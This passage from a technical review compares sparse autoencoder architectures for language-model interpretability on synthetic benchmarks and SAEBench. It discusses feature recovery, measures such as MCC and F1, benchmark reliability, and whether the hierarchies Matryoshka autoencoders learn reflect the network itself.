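Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but low MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders performed similarly to each other and came between these two. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features much more accurately than any autoencoder did.

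The data suit Matryoshka autoencoders unusually well. The trees have 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, and the roots are the most frequent features. The Matryoshka prefixes contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the first prefix had one latent for each root. Matryoshka autoencoders also led on a version with deeper trees, but that version had 128 roots too. A stricter test would use prefixes that don't match the hierarchy.

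The benchmark is also a weak test of co-occurrence outside hierarchies. To correlate features, it draws correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. With the standard settings, the correlation between two of these numbers typically has a magnitude of about 0.05. For two features that are each active 1% of the time, a Gaussian correlation of +0.05 makes joint firing only about 1.4 times as common as expected by chance, whereas φ = 0.5 makes it about 50 times as common.

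Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of these correlations. Stronger correlation slightly lowered F1 and raised the explained variance of most autoencoders, as we would expect if latents mix correlated features. However, the generator rescales the correlations when they become too large for its method. Its formulas limit their typical size to about 0.08 with the standard number of underlying factors, even at the highest setting tested. We can therefore conclude little from the small effect about strongly correlated groups of features.

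### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to find out why matching pursuit recovered features poorly. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and the other autoencoders explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit fits accidental overlaps between features.

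This could happen because the dictionary is too small for all the features, so something usually remains after matching pursuit has found the features that the dictionary represents. In the remaining rounds, matching pursuit can reduce this remainder with any latent that points in a similar direction. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions accounts for about 5% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector in 256 dimensions, compared with about 0.9% in 1,536 dimensions. Matching pursuit can repeat this search in every round, and training can adjust the directions to make the search more effective.

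An ordinary encoder is less able to exploit such accidents because each latent has one fixed readout that must work on every input. The extra computation in matching pursuit improves reconstruction, but the training objective doesn't ensure that the chosen latents correspond to active features.

### Independent features as a control

Autoencoders can also fail when features are neither correlated nor hierarchical. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active independently on 0.625% of inputs, so each input had 20 active features on average. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

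BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In the BatchTopK autoencoder, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

An explained variance of 67% is less impressive given that an autoencoder can explain some of the variance of even a random vector. In 100 dimensions, any 20 independent directions explain about 20% of that variance, and the autoencoder can explain more by selecting a suitable 20 from 3,200 for each input.

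The feature values would be hard to recover here even with the true directions. For nonnegative values and random directions, ℓ1 recovery at this width typically stops being exact at about 16 active features, and only about a fifth of the inputs have that few. TopK's success therefore shows that an autoencoder can learn the directions even when ℓ1 recovery would usually fail to find the exact values in the same data.

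Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit of 20 active latents per input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to reach. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents, which fits the data better because the number of active features varies between inputs. BatchTopK's failure must come from the objective or the training process, because the data contain no co-occurrence to exploit.

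When feature frequencies varied from about 0.0003% to 6%, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%. All four types mainly found frequent features. Under this distribution, the most frequent 43% of features account for about 99% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 7–9% account for 50–59%. TopK may therefore have missed mostly features that had little effect on the activations, while the other types missed much more of the activity.

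### Conflicting rankings

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*. They measured recovery by the mean highest cosine similarity between true and learned directions.

| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
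| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka had the lowest recovery score here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best on the same benchmark. They had not tested TopK, so TopK's lead does not contradict their results, but the order of the other three autoencoders does.

The difference in measures probably explains only part of the conflict. MCC matches each latent to a different feature, while the highest similarity can match several latents to the same one. If both measures average over latents, the highest-similarity score can never be lower than MCC. Yet a later set of autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench*, including these three types, had MCC values of 0.56–0.79, well above the scores in the table for all but TopK. Differences in training or dictionary size probably contributed too. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka an extra training term for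 latents that had stopped firing, which improved its results, especially at low L0.

Rankings can also change with the distribution of feature values. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the values of active features vary much more, the standard autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty had the best MCC, and they do not know why. An architecture's rank therefore depends on the generator, the measure of recovery and the training settings, and neither benchmark shows which architecture is best for language models.

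### Results on SAEBench

SAEBench is a collection of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. Bussmann and colleagues used it to compare Matryoshka autoencoders with six other types on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The results below are for autoencoders with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
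| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 16,000 and then 65,000, Matryoshka's scores improved or stayed stable on almost all measures, while those of other types of autoencoder often got worse. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

Matryoshka also clearly led on two tests of whether latents separate concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which profession always coincides with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the latents linked to gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents linked to one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

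Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems with both TPP and SCR. On autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents, as if training made the autoencoders worse. On synthetic data, TPP scores with ten latents removed had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). SCR did better at this setting, with a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation with MCC was −0.64.

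SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the generator, so the synthetic results depend on the generator used. The decline during training appeared in a real language model, so it doesn't have this limitation. Matryoshka's lead on SCR and TPP is therefore weak evidence that it separates concepts better.

The audit did not cover the absorption test, which measures one specific error rather than overall quality. The difference between 0.05 and 0.49 is large, but the test counts only inactive latents. It could therefore overstate Matryoshka's advantage if training leaves parent latents active at a reduced value.

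Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can detect a labelled concept, held up better in the audit, especially in a newer version with 113 datasets. Matryoshka led on the older version at low L0. However, with one latent per concept, two individual scores on the older version must differ by about 0.035 to rule out random seed as the cause.

Chanin also compared four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of levels, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best variant was different for each starting point, so a single training run can't reliably show how many levels to use.

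An autoencoder can also score well without learning the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing and 0.66 on sparse probing, while unrestricted ones scored 0.72 on both.

This restriction still leaves substantial room for learning, because a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and reach 0.6 with any feature direction orthogonal to that point. By comparison, the best match among all 73,728 random starting directions would typically be about 0.09. When the researchers fixed the decoder directions completely, sparse probing still reached 0.69, but causal editing fell to about 0.55. Causal editing therefore gives some evidence of learned directions,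 while sparse probing with a single latent gives very little.

### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the network

A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents whether or not the features form a hierarchy. If the features are independent and have orthogonal directions, the inner levels reduce their error most by representing the features with the greatest variance. Early latents would then represent common or strong features, which need not be parents of the features that later latents represent.

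*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the training does not guarantee the same useful features across runs or sparsity levels. Even if the same features did recur, that would be weak evidence for a hierarchy, because the objective could produce the same artificial order every time.

A parent gate makes this problem worse, because the child latent can fire only with its parent, whatever the data look like. Suppose the gate makes a "music" latent the child of a "dog" latent, although the features are independent and dogs appear on 10% of inputs. A correct dog latent would block the music latent on 90% of the inputs with music. Training can avoid this loss by adding some of the music direction to the dog latent's encoder, so that the dog latent fires weakly on music. The latents would then show a perfect hierarchy, but the dog latent would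 no longer detect only dogs.

Matryoshka training can also harm the recovery of features that are correlated but have no hierarchy. If an inner dictionary has room for only one of two positively correlated features, a latent that mixes them gives a lower reconstruction error than a latent for one alone, even when the full dictionary has enough latents for both. Ordinary autoencoders with two latents avoided this mixing in the earlier hedging experiments.

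Showing that a hierarchy belongs to the network requires evidence from outside the autoencoder, from labelled texts, separately trained probes and interventions. For first letters, the earlier experiments on the word "short" in Gemma-2-2B included a probe and an intervention, so a general latent that stays active on "short" matches information the model uses. Many other parent and child latents have no such independent support.
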